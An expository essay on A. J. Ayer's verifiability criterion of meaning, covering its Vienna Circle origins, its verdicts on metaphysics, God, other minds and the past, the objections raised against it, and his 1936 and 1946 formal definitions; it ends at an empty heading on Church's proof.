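# Verificationism: Ayer's criterion of meaning, its self-refutation problem, and what can be kept as a practical policy

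## What the verifiability criterion was for

Verificationism is a family of views that tie a statement's meaning, or whether it has any meaning at all, to the possibility of checking it by experience. The version most English-speaking readers know comes from the British philosopher A. J. Ayer. In *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936), he put forward the verifiability criterion, which holds that a statement can be true or false only if the meanings of its words alone settle which it is, or if some possible observation bears on it. He argued that everything else that looks like a statement of fact is literally senseless.

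### Ending disputes that no evidence could settle

Ayer's practical aim was to end most of the traditional disputes of philosophers, which he thought "as unwarranted as they are unfruitful". His example of a genuine dispute concerns whether Goya painted a newly discovered picture. Experts compare it with Goya's accepted works, look for marks of forgery and search the records of the period. They may still disagree, but each knows what evidence would count for or against his opinion. Suppose the same experts then turn to philosophy. One maintains that the picture is a set of ideas in the perceiver's mind or God's, and another that it is objectively real. Both have seen and touched it, and neither can name an experience that would favour one view over the other. Ayer concluded that they had nothing to disagree about, though he thought they could recast part of the quarrel as a logical question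 about how to analyse statements that a thing exists.

Ayer attacked the meaning of such claims because he thought that merely calling them unproven was too weak. If a critic asks a metaphysician (here, someone who claims knowledge of a reality beyond all possible experience) how he got there from the evidence of his senses, the metaphysician can reply that he has a special faculty of intellectual intuition. Even if he has no such faculty and his reasoning is bad, his conclusion might still be true. Immanuel Kant had argued in the eighteenth century that the human mind falls into contradictions when it ventures beyond possible experience. Ayer replied that this makes the limit a fact about human minds, and leaves unclear how Kant could locate the limit without seeing past it. Ayer could avoid these difficulties by arguing that the sentences themselves express nothing true or false, since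 no faculty, human or superhuman, could then discover that they are true.

The charge of meaninglessness also applies to both sides of a dispute. Some followers of the German idealist tradition held that "the Absolute", roughly reality taken as a single whole, is beyond time. Passmore (1967), in *Logical Positivism*, points out that on the view Ayer took over, denying this is as nonsensical as asserting it. Ayer reached the same verdict about a transcendent God, so his view gives no more support to someone who flatly denies that such a God exists than to a believer.

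### Hume's division and its later form

The idea that genuine statements come in exactly two kinds is much older than Ayer. In his *Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding*, David Hume divided the objects of human reason into relations of ideas and matters of fact. "Three times five equals half of thirty" expresses a relation of ideas. Anyone can establish it by thinking, whatever the world contains, and anyone who denies it contradicts themselves. "The sun will rise tomorrow" expresses a matter of fact, because its denial may be false but is intelligible and involves no contradiction. Only experience can support the statement over its denial.

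Hume closed the book by applying the division to a library. He advised checking whether a volume of theology or scholastic metaphysics contains abstract reasoning about quantity or number, or reasoning from experience about matters of fact. If it contains neither, he wrote, "Commit it then to the flames". Ayer called this passage a rhetorical version of his own thesis, which overstates the similarity a little. Hume had just recommended that people confine their enquiries to subjects that suit "the narrow capacity of human understanding", which is advice about what people should study. He did complain elsewhere of meaningless expressions, but Passmore notes that earlier critics had generally called metaphysics empty, useless or unscientific. The claim that it is strictly meaningless dates from the twentieth century.

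Ayer kept Hume's division and restated it in terms of words. An analytic statement, such as the stock example "all bachelors are unmarried", is true or false solely because of the meanings of its words. The truth of a synthetic statement depends on how the world is. Ayer illustrated the difference with two statements about ants. Someone has to observe ants to find out whether some of them keep slaves. But anyone who knows how English speakers use "either", "or" and "none" can tell that "either some ants are parasitic or none are" is true, and learns nothing about ants from it.

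The terms "analytic" and "synthetic" come from Kant, but Ayer thought Kant had treated two different tests as one. Kant sometimes asked whether we already think of the predicate in thinking of the subject, and sometimes whether we could deny the statement without contradiction. The two tests can give different results. A person can think of the sum of seven and five without thinking of twelve, but Ayer held that no one can deny that seven and five make twelve without self-contradiction. He kept only the test of contradiction.

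Mathematics was the hard case for anyone who held that knowledge of the world comes only from experience, because arithmetic seems certain even though nobody runs experiments to confirm it. Ayer admitted that his main argument would fail if arithmetic were a body of truths about the world that people could know without observation. So he tried to show that arithmetic makes no claim about the world. Suppose you count what you took to be five pairs of objects and get nine. You will decide that you miscounted, that something went missing, or that there were never five pairs, rather than that twice five is sometimes nine. Ayer inferred that we hold such truths fixed by the way we use the symbols. He added that they can still surprise us because our intellects are limited. Few people, for example, see at a glance that 91 × 79 is 7189.

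The American philosopher W. V. Quine later rejected the distinction between analytic and synthetic statements. As Uebel (2019) observes in *Verificationism and (Some of) its Discontents*, much of the large dispute over this distinction has little to do with verificationism.

### Cognitive meaning, observation and entailment

When Ayer and his allies, who came to be known as the positivists, called a sentence meaningless, they meant that it had no cognitive meaning. Cognitive meaning, which Ayer called "literal meaning", is whatever in a sentence makes it true or false. Emotive meaning is the feeling that a sentence expresses or arouses. "My neighbour has bought a dog" and "my neighbour has bought a wretched dog" have the same cognitive meaning if "wretched" only expresses the speaker's annoyance, since the same events would make both true. On this account, some sentences have only emotive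 meaning. Carnap and Ayer took "stealing is wrong" to express disapproval, or to discourage theft, without conveying information. Metaphysical sentences also carry feeling, and Passmore stresses that the positivists did not confuse them with nonsense syllables. They denied only that such sentences give information about what exists.

Philosophers had usually defined a proposition as something true or false. On that definition, no proposition can be meaningless, so the criterion has nothing to test. Ayer therefore stipulated that every indicative sentence, meaningful or not, expresses a "statement", and that only a literally meaningful sentence expresses a "proposition". One can then ask whether any statement has cognitive meaning without assuming the answer.

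Applying the criterion also requires observation statements. An observation statement, such as "there is a robin on the windowsill", records an actual or possible observation. A possible observation is one that someone would make by looking, even if nobody looks.

Other statements connect with observation statements partly through entailment. One or more statements entail another if they cannot all be true while it is false. In Ayer's example, "all Bretons are Frenchmen" and "all Frenchmen are Europeans" together entail "all Bretons are Europeans". A statement about the world rarely entails an observation on its own. "The oven is at 200 degrees" does not entail that anyone will see a thermometer reading 200, but the observation follows if we add that there is an accurate thermometer in the oven and that someone with good eyesight is reading it correctly. Deciding how freely to allow such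 added premises proved very difficult.

Entailment is also much stronger than evidence. Blood on a man's coat may be evidence that he committed a murder, but neither entails the other, because blood can get on a coat in other ways and a murderer can keep his coat clean.

### From Vienna to Oxford

Ayer drew most of these ideas from the Vienna Circle, a discussion group that formed around Moritz Schlick after he took up a chair of philosophy in Vienna in 1922. Schlick had trained as a scientist under the physicist Max Planck and had made his name interpreting Einstein's theory of relativity. Rudolf Carnap, who was trained in physics and mathematics and came to Vienna in 1926, wrote more freely than the others, and outsiders came to regard him as the group's leading exponent. Otto Neurath, an economist, saw traditional metaphysics as an instrument of social and political reaction. According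 to Passmore, he wanted the Circle to act like a political party and destroy metaphysics. From 1931 the group's ideas became known as "logical positivism".

Ludwig Wittgenstein never joined the Circle, but he talked regularly with some of its members, and his *Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus* deeply influenced its discussions. In conversations with Schlick and the philosopher Friedrich Waismann in December 1929 and January 1930, he remarked that the sense of a proposition is its verification, or the method of its verification. Schlick and Waismann soon adopted the formula, and the Circle credited him with the principle. Carnap traced it back to the *Tractatus*. Uebel thinks that was a mistake, because in the *Tractatus* meaning depends on the conditions under which a proposition is true, with no mention of how anyone would find out whether it is. Carnap had already published a formal test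 of factual content in 1928, before those conversations.

Ayer had wanted to study with Wittgenstein in Cambridge, but his Oxford tutor Gilbert Ryle, who had met Schlick at a congress in 1930, persuaded him to go to Vienna instead and bring back the Vienna Circle's latest results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alfred Jules Ayer* reports that he attended the Circle's private meetings between January and March 1933 with Schlick, Waismann, the logician Kurt Gödel and others. Quine was there too. Carnap, the member to whom Ayer later said he owed most, had already left for Prague. Ayer's German was shaky, and in February he wrote to Ryle, "On the whole I have got very little out of them all".

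When Ayer was back in Oxford, his friend Isaiah Berlin asked him why he didn't write a book about what he had learned, and he wrote one in eighteen months, according to Philosophy Now's *AJ Ayer 1910 1989*. *Language, Truth and Logic* came out in January 1936, when he was twenty-five. It did much to introduce English-speaking philosophers to the Vienna Circle's debates, though somewhat inaccurately. Vrahimis complains in *Language, Truth, and Logic and the Anglophone reception of the Vienna Circle* that Ayer never distinguished his own views from the Circle's, so readers easily confused the two.

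A second edition followed in 1946, with a long new introduction. By then the work had become something of a textbook. In the introduction, Ayer called the book "a young man's book", regretted its harsh tone and replaced his first exact statement of the criterion, which he now saw was far too permissive. He left the main text unchanged, so anyone who quotes "Ayer's view" has to specify the year.

### Whether a statement has meaning, and what its meaning is

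"Verificationism" names two different doctrines, which Uebel argues critics have long conflated. One is a criterion of meaningfulness, a yes-or-no test of whether a statement has cognitive meaning, such as Carnap's test of 1928. The other is a theory of meaning, an account of what a statement's meaning consists in, such as Wittgenstein's remark taken at face value. The criterion can be used without the theory, much as a cook can use litmus paper to sort acids from alkalis without knowing what acidity consists in.

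Someone can use the verifiability criterion to test whether a sentence is meaningful without holding that the sentence's meaning consists in how it would be verified. A detective on the murder case might accept the criterion and refuse to discuss any suspicion on which no possible observation would bear. She will discuss "the butler killed the guest", because blood on his coat, a fingerprint or a witness would make it more or less likely. But if asked what the sentence means, she will say that the butler killed the guest, without mentioning coats or fingerprints. The sentence is true if he did it and false if he didn't, and it stays true if he burned the coat and nobody ever catches him.

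Someone who holds that the meaning of the sentence is the method of verifying it has to explain whether that meaning changed when police laboratories learned to match DNA. The detective doesn't have to explain this. A defender of the theory can answer that the meaning always included every conceivable test, even those nobody had yet thought of, and Schlick did count any logically conceivable test. That answer may be good enough.

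From 1935, Carnap distinguished a statement's truth from its verification. He gave up the verificationist theory of meaning but kept a criterion of meaningfulness. It is less clear whether Ayer separated his criterion from a theory of meaning. In 1946 he used the example of a bloodstained coat to illustrate that evidence for a statement need not be part of its meaning, but he also held that every statement about a material thing has some observation statement as part of its meaning. Uebel reads Ayer's criterion as relying on a theory of meaning that Ayer left vague.

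Anyone who accepts the theory must also accept a criterion, because if meaning consists in conditions of verification, a statement without such conditions has no meaning. The detective example shows that one can accept a criterion without accepting the theory, so an objection can defeat the theory without defeating the criterion. Berlin, for instance, objected in the late 1930s that we have to understand a statement before we can work out how to verify it. This is a serious problem for a theory on which understanding a statement consists in knowing how to verify it, but much less of one for the detective, who understands the accusation before looking for evidence. An objection that defeats every form of the criterion, however, also defeats the theory. The self-refutation objection, that the criterion does not meet its own standard, is of this more serious kind.

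## How Ayer's criterion sorts sentences

Under the verifiability criterion Ayer stated in 1936, a sentence is "factually significant to any given person" if and only if that person knows what observations would lead them, under certain conditions, to accept the proposition it purports to express as true or reject it as false. If the person could assume it true, or assume it false, and still expect any future experience whatever, then for that person it is either a tautology (Ayer's usual word for an analytic truth) or a mere "pseudo-proposition".

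The first step in applying Ayer's criterion is to ask whether the meanings of the words settle whether a sentence is true. They do for "no bachelor is married", so it is analytic. They don't for "there is a leak under the sink", so the next step is to ask what observations would bear on it. A wet cupboard floor would count for it and a dry one against it, so the sentence is factual. A sentence that fails both tests is literally senseless, however strongly it moves people. Ayer stressed that it has to fail both, since the truths of arithmetic have no factual content but are not nonsense. He treated questions the same way, so a grammatical question is not genuine if no observation would lead us towards an answer.

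The same sentence can be an empirical claim for one speaker and a tautology for another. Most people who say "all men are mortal" are making a generalisation that future experience could overturn. But a philosopher may refuse to call anything a man unless it is mortal, and for him the sentence is a tautology. So to sort a sentence, we sometimes have to find out how its speaker would treat an apparent exception.

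### Significant to whom?

The words "any given person" make a sentence's factual significance depend on what each person knows. Suppose a radiologist tells a patient that he has a hairline fracture of the scaphoid. She knows what the X-ray would show, but he doesn't know which bone the scaphoid is or what a fracture in it looks like. Taken literally, Ayer's wording makes the sentence factually significant to her and not to him. One could reply that the patient does know a test, which is to ask the radiologist, but a reader of metaphysics could equally propose to ask the metaphysician. Ayer would have to add that testimony counts only when it rests on somebody's observations, and the criterion would then depend on other people's experience as well.

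The criterion's relativity to a person also weakens the charge against metaphysics. Pelletier and Linsky (2018), in *Verification*, point out that the positivists concluded that a sentence about the Absolute was not meaningful at all, rather than meaningful for the metaphysician but not for them. A criterion tied to one person shows only that the sentence isn't meaningful for the critic, unless the critic can show that the metaphysician doesn't know how to verify it either. The critic may also be mistaken. Ayer wrote that if we can discover no relevant observation, we must conclude that the sentence expresses no genuine question as far as we are concerned, but people sometimes fail to discover a test because they haven't been ingenious enough.

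Ayer's tutor Ryle called this version "verifiability-by-me" and quickly dismissed it. Uebel explains that Ayer kept it because of his phenomenalism, the view that statements about material things are really statements about actual and possible sense-experiences. If all my knowledge of the world concerns the experiences I have or could have, it is natural to ask what I could observe. The American pragmatist C. I. Lewis had noticed something similar in the Vienna Circle. In *Experience and meaning* (1934), he argued that the positivists' rejection of metaphysics did not follow from the demand for empirical meaning alone, but also reflected their "methodological solipsism", the practice of building all knowledge from one person's experience.

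When Ayer restated the criterion in 1946, he dropped the reference to a person and asked only whether a statement was analytic or empirically verifiable. The difficulty returned when he discussed other people's minds.

### Observations nobody can yet make

For a factual statement to be meaningful, Ayer required only that it be verifiable in principle, even if no one could yet test it. Many statements are also verifiable in practice, meaning that we could check them if we took enough trouble. His example of one that was verifiable only in principle was the statement that there are mountains on the far side of the moon. No rocket could take him there in 1936, but he knew what he would look for if he arrived, and that was enough to make the statement significant. In 1959 a Soviet probe photographed the far side, so on Ayer's account a statement that was already meaningful became verifiable in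 practice.

Ayer took the example from Schlick, who used the moon again in *Unanswerable Questions* (1935), an essay in the journal The Philosopher. Schlick was confident that human beings would never travel round the moon, but he said that only "brute facts" prevented it, such as the moon's distance and lack of breathable air, and that anyone can imagine those facts being different. He went further than Ayer's example requires by counting a question as answerable in principle even if a law of nature makes it impossible to answer, provided that we can say how the law would have to change.

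Whether a sentence is verifiable in principle depends on the kind of possibility meant. According to Uebel, Schlick wanted a test to be logically possible, while Carnap wanted it to be possible under the actual laws of nature. Schlick thought that "I shall survive my death" was verifiable, since one need only wait and see. Uebel doubts that Carnap would have agreed. Ayer was stricter than Schlick, but for a different reason. He allowed that "men do not ever die" is meaningful and, on the evidence, false. But he defined a person's identity through the identity of their body, so he thought it self-contradictory to say that someone survives the annihilation of their body. He considered an imperceptible soul that lives on to be a metaphysical invention. He later noted that the contradiction disappears if one defines personal identity psychologically. Philosophers who agreed that a statement must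 be verifiable in principle could therefore still disagree about a particular sentence, because they had different views about laws of nature or about what a person is.

Ayer contrasted the lunar mountains with a remark he said he had taken at random from *Appearance and Reality*, by the British idealist F. H. Bradley: "the Absolute enters into, but is itself incapable of, evolution and progress". He could conceive of no observation, from any position in space and with any equipment, that would help decide whether this was true. He allowed that Bradley might have been using English words in an unusual sense to mean something that could be checked, but held that Bradley had communicated nothing until he explained how to check it. Ayer thought that Bradley would instead have admitted that the remark was neither a tautology nor open to any test, in which case it had no literal significance even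 for Bradley. Ayer's step from "senseless to me" to "senseless" therefore depends on what he expected the metaphysician to concede.

### Why evidence is enough

Ayer called a statement verifiable in the strong sense if experience could establish its truth conclusively, and verifiable in the weak sense if experience could make it probable. Schlick and Waismann had required strong verifiability, which Ayer thought would rule out far too many statements as meaningless.

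The statement "arsenic is poisonous" covers an unlimited number of cases, so no finite series of observations can conclusively verify it. If only conclusively verifiable statements are significant, it is as meaningless as Bradley's statement. Schlick had accepted something close to that, and treated scientific laws as instructions for forming statements rather than as statements. Ayer wrote that some positivists called such laws nonsense of an essentially important type, and he thought the word "important" was "simply an attempt to hedge". Statements about the remote past would also fail this test, since historians' evidence can only make them highly probable.

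Ayer then generalised the point. He held that no statement except a tautology can be more than a probable hypothesis. If so, no statement of fact could meet the strong requirement, and none would count as significant. He called the requirement "self-stultifying" for that reason. This differs from the self-refutation objection, which concerns the status of the criterion itself.

Ayer also rejected the proposal, which he attributed to the Austrian philosopher Karl Popper, that a statement is significant only if some observation could definitely refute it. The proposal tries to save certainty, since a single person who thrived on arsenic would seem to refute the law that arsenic is poisonous, even though no number of deaths could prove it. Ayer objected that an experiment always tests a whole system of hypotheses. If a law predicts that a copper rod will lengthen when heated, and the rod stays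 the same, we may give up the law, but we may also decide that the heater was broken, the rod was not pure copper, or we hallucinated the result. Logic forbids us only to contradict ourselves. In practice we do revise our laws, because we want a system that predicts what will happen, and one that has failed once is likely to fail again. Someone who kept the law whatever happened would have turned it into a definition. But no observation forces us to reject it. This seems right as an objection to refutability as a test of meaning. It is less clearly an objection to Popper, who, as Uebel notes, proposed falsifiability to separate science from other things, not sense from nonsense.

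So Ayer fell back on weak verification, under which we ask whether any observations would be "relevant to the determination of its truth or falsehood" for a supposed statement of fact. He tried to define "relevant" by what one can deduce from the statement together with other premises, but the definition failed badly.

Ten years later Ayer saw that he had undermined his own distinction. If no factual statement can be conclusively verified, nothing is verifiable in the strong sense, and there is no point in calling the other sense weak. By then, however, he allowed an exception for what he called basic propositions. These record only the content of a single present experience, so the experience itself verifies them conclusively. A speaker can choose the wrong words for the experience but cannot otherwise be mistaken, which Ayer described as "nothing venture, nothing lose". Such a record also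 gives nobody new information, not even the speaker. Nearly everything people say goes beyond recording a present experience, so he still needed the weak sense.

### Substance, the Goya and God

Ayer's clearest targets included the dispute between monists, who hold that reality is a single substance, and pluralists, who hold that it is many. He said both sides admit that they can imagine no experience that would favour either view, so neither claim is meaningful. He blamed grammar for much of the trouble. When we say that a thing has certain properties, the sentence needs a subject, so we come to believe in a "substance" distinct from everything we could observe about the thing. Philosophers who worry about "Being" make a similar mistake when they conclude that existing is something martyrs do because "martyrs exist" looks like "martyrs suffer".

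Many monists also held that every event is causally connected with every other. That claim passes Ayer's criterion, but he thought the evidence was against it. When predicting tomorrow's rain, for example, he assumed that he could ignore the Emperor of Manchukuo's present state of mind. If every event affected every other, forecasters who left out nearly all the data would rarely succeed, but they often do.

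Ayer's verdict on the disputed Goya depends on the meaning of "real". The word ordinarily contrasts with "illusory", and the experts have settled whether the picture is real in that sense by looking at it and touching it. The realist and the idealist are contrasting "real" with "ideal", and no further looking or touching would help either of them. Ayer applied the same reasoning to the claim that the whole world of the senses is unreal. Our senses sometimes deceive us, but we find this out through further experience, when something we expected to see or feel isn't there, and no such discovery could show that all experience is deceptive.

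Ayer first argued that God's existence cannot be proved. A proof needs certain premises, and he held that only tautologies are certain, but only more tautologies can be deduced from them. He then argued that God's existence cannot even be probable. If it were, "God exists" would be an empirical hypothesis, and it would let us deduce observations that we could not deduce from our other beliefs alone. Believers sometimes point to the regularity of nature. Ayer answered that if "God exists" entails only that events occur in certain regular sequences, then it asserts nothing more than that regularity, and no religious person would accept that this was all they meant. If they mean a transcendent being whom no such observations could define, he held, then "God" is a metaphysical term and the sentence is neither true nor false.

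The criterion alone does not exclude a believer who holds that the order of nature makes God's existence somewhat more probable. To pass, a statement needs only some relevant observation, and Ayer himself said that it need not be equivalent to any finite number of observation statements. The believer could therefore mean more by "God" than the order of nature, just as a detective means more by "he committed the murder" than that there is blood on the suspect's coat. To exclude this position, Ayer needs the further claim that a statement has no factual meaning beyond what possible observations supply. In 1946 he said that anyone who accepts the criterion must accept this about statements affirming a deity, but the bare criterion does not include this claim about what meaning consists in. His argument works better against a believer who denies that any observation could ever bear on God's existence.

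By Ayer's criterion, the atheist's denial is as meaningless as the believer's assertion, because only a meaningful statement can be meaningfully denied. Ayer also rejected agnosticism, because the agnostic thinks that one of the two sentences is true and that we cannot tell which, whereas Ayer held that neither is true. He offered believers the comfort that their assertions cannot be false either, as he had with moralists, whose judgements he took to express feelings. He did allow that some talk of gods is factual. If a man says "Jehovah is angry" when and only when it thunders, and means only that it is thundering, his sentence is true whenever it thunders.

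Mystics could reply that they know God by a kind of intuition that Ayer did not share. Ayer set no limit on how people might arrive at truths, but he wanted results that others could test by observation, and mystics often say that what they have seen cannot be put into words. He concluded that they had learned, at most, something about their own minds.

### Other people's minds

So far Ayer had applied the criterion to claims that many of his readers were happy to give up, but hardly anyone would give up "my sister has toothache". He held that I can never have her experiences, since each experience belongs to only one person. If that means I can't possibly observe them, then by his criterion the claim that she has toothache is as meaningless to me as claims about the Absolute.

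The traditional argument for other minds is an analogy. My sister's body resembles mine and behaves as mine does when I am in pain, so she probably feels what I feel. Ayer rejected this because no argument can make a completely unverifiable hypothesis probable. If her pain is something I could not conceivably observe, the resemblance between our bodies is no evidence for it. He concluded that this description of her pain must be wrong, and that I have to define other people's experiences by what I can observe, namely how they behave and would behave if tested.

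This gave Ayer a test for telling a conscious being from a machine. If something looks like a conscious being, he argued, the only possible ground for calling it a dummy or a machine is that it fails one of the empirical tests for consciousness. He held that if it would respond to every conceivable test as a conscious being must, it is conscious by definition, and there is no further question about whether it feels anything. He denied that this turns other people into robots, since a person differs from a robot in exactly the behaviour that the tests would reveal.

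Ayer gave a parallel account of colour, in which two people have the same colour sense if they sort coloured things in the same way. He rejected the objection that one of them might still see green wherever the other sees red, with neither ever able to find out. He argued that if the content of another person's sensations is defined by what I can observe, those sensations cannot differ from mine in a way I could never observe.

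The most obvious difficulty is that people do not define their own toothaches in terms of behaviour, or watch their behaviour to find out whether a tooth hurts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that Ayer analysed statements about his own experiences in terms of the experiences themselves, and statements about other people's in terms of their behaviour. So if Ann says "I have toothache" and Ben says "Ann has toothache", it is hard to see how they can be saying the same thing, or how Ben could contradict her by denying it. Ayer also took Ann's own statement to concern her experience, and he later acknowledged that to be consistent he should have given it a behavioural analysis too. Tying significance to "any given person" therefore creates a problem, because the method of verification differs from one person to the next and the meaning seems to differ with it.

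Ayer never settled the matter to his own satisfaction. In 1940 he suggested that it is only a contingent fact that a given experience belongs to one person's history rather than another's. In that case I could conceivably have had my sister's toothache, and the argument from analogy might work after all. By 1946 he found this "very dubious" because, as we use the words, two people cannot share one experience. He was inclined to return to the behavioural account, but admitted that its "air of paradox" kept him from being confident it was true.

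### The past

We can no longer observe past events such as Queen Elizabeth's death in 1603. In 1936 Ayer dealt with this by treating every factual statement as a rule for anticipating experience. On this view, a statement about the past is a rule for predicting what documents, bones or ruins we would find if we looked in the right places. He found nothing "excessively paradoxical" in this, and suspected that those who objected were assuming that the past is somehow "objectively there", which he considered a metaphysical assumption.

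The objection is stronger than he allowed. The philosopher Margaret MacDonald had raised it two years before Ayer's book appeared. Vlasits, in *Margaret MacDonald's Scientific Common-Sense Philosophy*, describes her as a central figure in the early history of analytic philosophy in Britain. MacDonald asked what future experience of hers could be the whole meaning of "Queen Elizabeth died in 1603" or "the plesiosaurus once lived upon the earth". If a fire destroyed every record of Elizabeth's death tomorrow, we could no longer expect to have such experiences, but she would still have died in 1603.

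In 1946 Ayer conceded that no present or future observation is necessary for a statement about the past to be true. Such a statement implies that someone would have observed certain things if they had been there at the time. We can't meet that condition, just as a person in London can't be in Sydney at the same moment. Ayer held that the time at which a person lives is a contingent fact, like their location. So if distant events are observable in principle, past events are too.

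This makes statements about the past as meaningful as statements about the far side of the moon, and it is probably the best use he made of "in principle". But it leaves very little connection between a statement's meaning and any evidence that people could get. The Oxford philosopher Michael Dummett later took the opposite course. *On Time chez Dummett* (2014) illustrates his problem using the statement that it rained on the battlefield of Hastings eleven days before the battle in 1066. We will almost certainly never have evidence either way. For Ayer in 1946, the statement is significant because anyone standing in the field would have got wet or stayed dry. In 1969 Dummett formulated a view on which we cannot assume that such a statement is either true or false when we have no effective way of deciding it. He did not call it meaningless. His view keeps meaning tied to evidence that people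 can obtain, but gives up the ordinary conviction that it either rained that day or didn't.

### Must one understand a sentence before verifying it?

MacDonald had a more general objection to Schlick's 1932 London lectures. Schlick had said that understanding a proposition and indicating how to verify it are "identical procedures". She replied, "how do I know what experiences will verify what propositions?" She thought she had to understand a proposition before she could know what to look for. Isaiah Berlin restated the point in 1939 and called the mistake a *hysteron proteron*, a Greek term for putting the later thing first.

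Pelletier and Linsky, who traced the history of the argument, illustrate it with the sentence "That colourful butterfly used to be an ugly brown pupa". To check it, you might try to trace the insect's history, or rely on what biologists know about how butterflies develop. You would not check the colour of a nearby wall, or wait to see whether the butterfly became a hummingbird. You know which checks are relevant because you already know what the sentence means. On their view, we work out what a sentence means before we work out what would verify it, and verificationists go wrong by merging the two steps.

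Berlin himself thought the objection looked more formidable than it was. A verificationist can say that understanding a sentence is the same thing as knowing in what circumstances it would correctly describe things, so neither has to come first. Pelletier and Linsky find this unconvincing, because someone who did not understand the sentence could not know which circumstances were relevant. That is true, but it doesn't seem to answer Berlin, because if the two are the same knowledge, we should expect anyone who lacks one to lack the other.

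In his 1936 reply, Schlick agreed that "you cannot even start verifying before you know the meaning", and explained knowing the meaning as knowing that verification is possible. People give a sentence its meaning by laying down rules for using it, he said, and to know those rules is to know when it would be true. He rejected the idea that meaning is already in a sentence "like a nut in its shell", and that we try out various tests until one works and reveals it. Pelletier and Linsky object that this only moves the problem, because someone has to state the rules in words, and we must already understand those words. Schlick's answer was that explanations in words must eventually end in pointing to examples or, for words such as "because", in showing people the situations in which to use them.

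Uebel thinks that the critics have confused the question of what a competent speaker knows with the question of how somebody becomes a competent speaker or deciphers an unfamiliar inscription. Verificationists were answering only the first, and they could agree that a person has to learn a language before testing anything said in it. If the critics then ask how there can be meaning at all, Uebel replies that no one in the Vienna Circle was trying to explain that. He adds that the objection does not affect a mere criterion of meaningfulness, as the detective example suggests.

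That defence is harder for Ayer to use, because he wanted to show that metaphysicians were talking nonsense. Before we can decide that no observation bears on Bradley's sentence, we have to grasp it well enough to consider which observations might. We recognise the grammar and most of the words. If that amounts to understanding the sentence, then it has some meaning before anyone applies the test, and Ayer has to explain why this falls short of cognitive meaning. He did not take up this objection in 1946, although he answered another from the same paper by Berlin. Uebel suspects that Ayer thought Berlin had already dealt with it, as do Pelletier and Linsky.

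Carnap (1936) was more cautious. He agreed that we must know what a sentence means before we try to find out whether it is true, but he equated being meaningful with being verifiable only as "a rough first approximation". He said that the real problem was to determine the precise relation between meaning and verification.

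## Attempts to state the criterion exactly

In 1936 Ayer required only that some possible observation be relevant to a supposed statement of fact, but he later called the word "relevant" "uncomfortably vague". The vagueness matters because his opponents could disagree with him about which observations are relevant. A believer may say that the order of nature bears on God's existence, and an atheist may deny it. The criterion doesn't help them unless someone can explain what makes an observation relevant. So Ayer tried to define relevance through entailment, which is a matter of logic and leaves less to judgement.

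Ayer had already rejected the stricter tests, on which observations must conclusively prove a statement or conclusively refute it. Carl Hempel, a German-born philosopher who had worked with the Vienna Circle's allies in Berlin, gave further reasons in *The Empiricist Criterion of Meaning* (1950). Observing one unicorn would prove that unicorns exist, but no finite number of observations could prove that they don't. A test that requires proof therefore makes "unicorns exist" meaningful and its denial meaningless, even though the denial of a statement that can be true or false must also be true or false. A test that requires refutation makes the opposite mistake. Accepting statements that pass either test would let in both of these but still exclude "every liquid has a boiling point", because no finite number of observations could check every liquid or show that a particular liquid boils at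 no temperature.

### The 1936 definition

On Ayer's first exact definition, a statement S is factual if there are an observation statement O and some other premises P such that:

- S and P together entail O, and
- P alone does not entail O.

In other words, adding S to certain premises lets us deduce an observation that we could not deduce from those premises alone. *Ayer on the criterion of verifiability* (2004), a set of lecture notes from the University of Notre Dame, gives the example "Most apples are red", which entails nothing about any particular apple. But if we add the premise that these five items are all the apples there are, it follows that at least three are red. The definition also covers statements about things nobody can see. "This liquid consists mainly of H2O molecules" entails that the liquid will boil at 100°C if we add the premise that anything made mainly of H2O molecules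 does.

The trouble is that Ayer set no limit on P. Isaiah Berlin pointed out in 1939 that anyone can invent a premise to do the work. Ayer accepted the objection and illustrated it in 1946 with two sentences:

- The Absolute is lazy.
- If the Absolute is lazy, this is white.

"The Absolute is lazy" and "if the Absolute is lazy, this is white" together entail the observation statement "this is white". The second sentence doesn't entail it alone, since the Absolute may not be lazy. So "the Absolute is lazy" counts as factual, and so does the second sentence, with the first as its added premise. The same method works for any other sentence S if we add "if S then O", where O is an observation statement that doesn't already follow from that conditional. Kaplan noted in *Significance and Analyticity*, a paper he read in 1959 and published in 1975, that such an O is always available if S is not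 analytic.

Ayer added that the same trick defeats a test of falsifiability, because any observation O contradicts the combination of S and "if S then not O". Banning all added premises would block the trick, but it would make the test far too strict. Hempel observed that even "all flamingoes are pink" yields "that thing is pink" only when we add "that thing is a flamingo".

### The 1946 definition

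Ayer's second definition restricts the added premises. A statement is directly verifiable if:

- it is itself an observation statement, or
- together with one or more observation statements, it entails an observation statement that does not follow from those others alone.

A statement is indirectly verifiable if:

- together with certain other premises, it entails one or more directly verifiable statements that do not follow from those premises alone, and
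- each of those premises is analytic, directly verifiable, or "capable of being independently established as indirectly verifiable".

A statement that is not analytic now has literal meaning if and only if it is directly or indirectly verifiable.

For direct verification, Ayer closed the loophole Berlin had found by allowing only observation statements as added premises. "All flamingoes are pink" still meets the criterion because the premise it needs, "that thing is a flamingo", is an observation statement. "If the Absolute is lazy, this is white" is not an observation statement, so Ayer's rule excludes it as a premise for verifying "the Absolute is lazy".

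Ayer couldn't always limit the extra premises to observation statements, because we can test many scientific hypotheses only with the help of other theory. Hempel's example is the hypothesis that the agent of tuberculosis is rod-shaped. To deduce what someone will see in a sample, we also need premises about how microscopes work. Ayer therefore allowed such premises in indirect verification, provided that they were analytic or had passed the test themselves. The conditional about the Absolute fails the direct test. It would be true if the Absolute weren't lazy, so no new observation statement follows from combining it with any others.

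The word "independently" closes another gap. Without it, each of the two sentences about the Absolute would be an acceptable premise for testing the other, and both would pass.

Ayer allowed analytic premises because theoretical physics uses terms that don't stand for anything observable. He supposed that a "dictionary" could turn statements containing these terms into verifiable ones, and that its entries would be analytic because they only gave the meanings of words. He thought metaphysicians provide no such dictionary.

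But even a simple entry is hard to write. Hempel considered defining "x has a temperature of 20 degrees" as "if a thermometer is in contact with x, it registers 20 degrees". In the standard logic of the time, "if p then q" is true whenever p is false, so everything that isn't touching a thermometer would have a temperature of 20 degrees, and also of 500. We mean that a thermometer would register 20 degrees if it were touching x, but Hempel complained that nobody had a satisfactory theory of such "would" statements. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ayer conceded in 1973 that we cannot define the quantitative concepts of science in terms of what we can observe.

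Ayer had also noticed in 1946 that "entails" was too strict. The statement that there is a table in the next room does not entail that I will have any particular visual experience when I go and look. He therefore held that a statement about a material thing entails only that some observation from an indefinitely large range would occur.

### Church's proof

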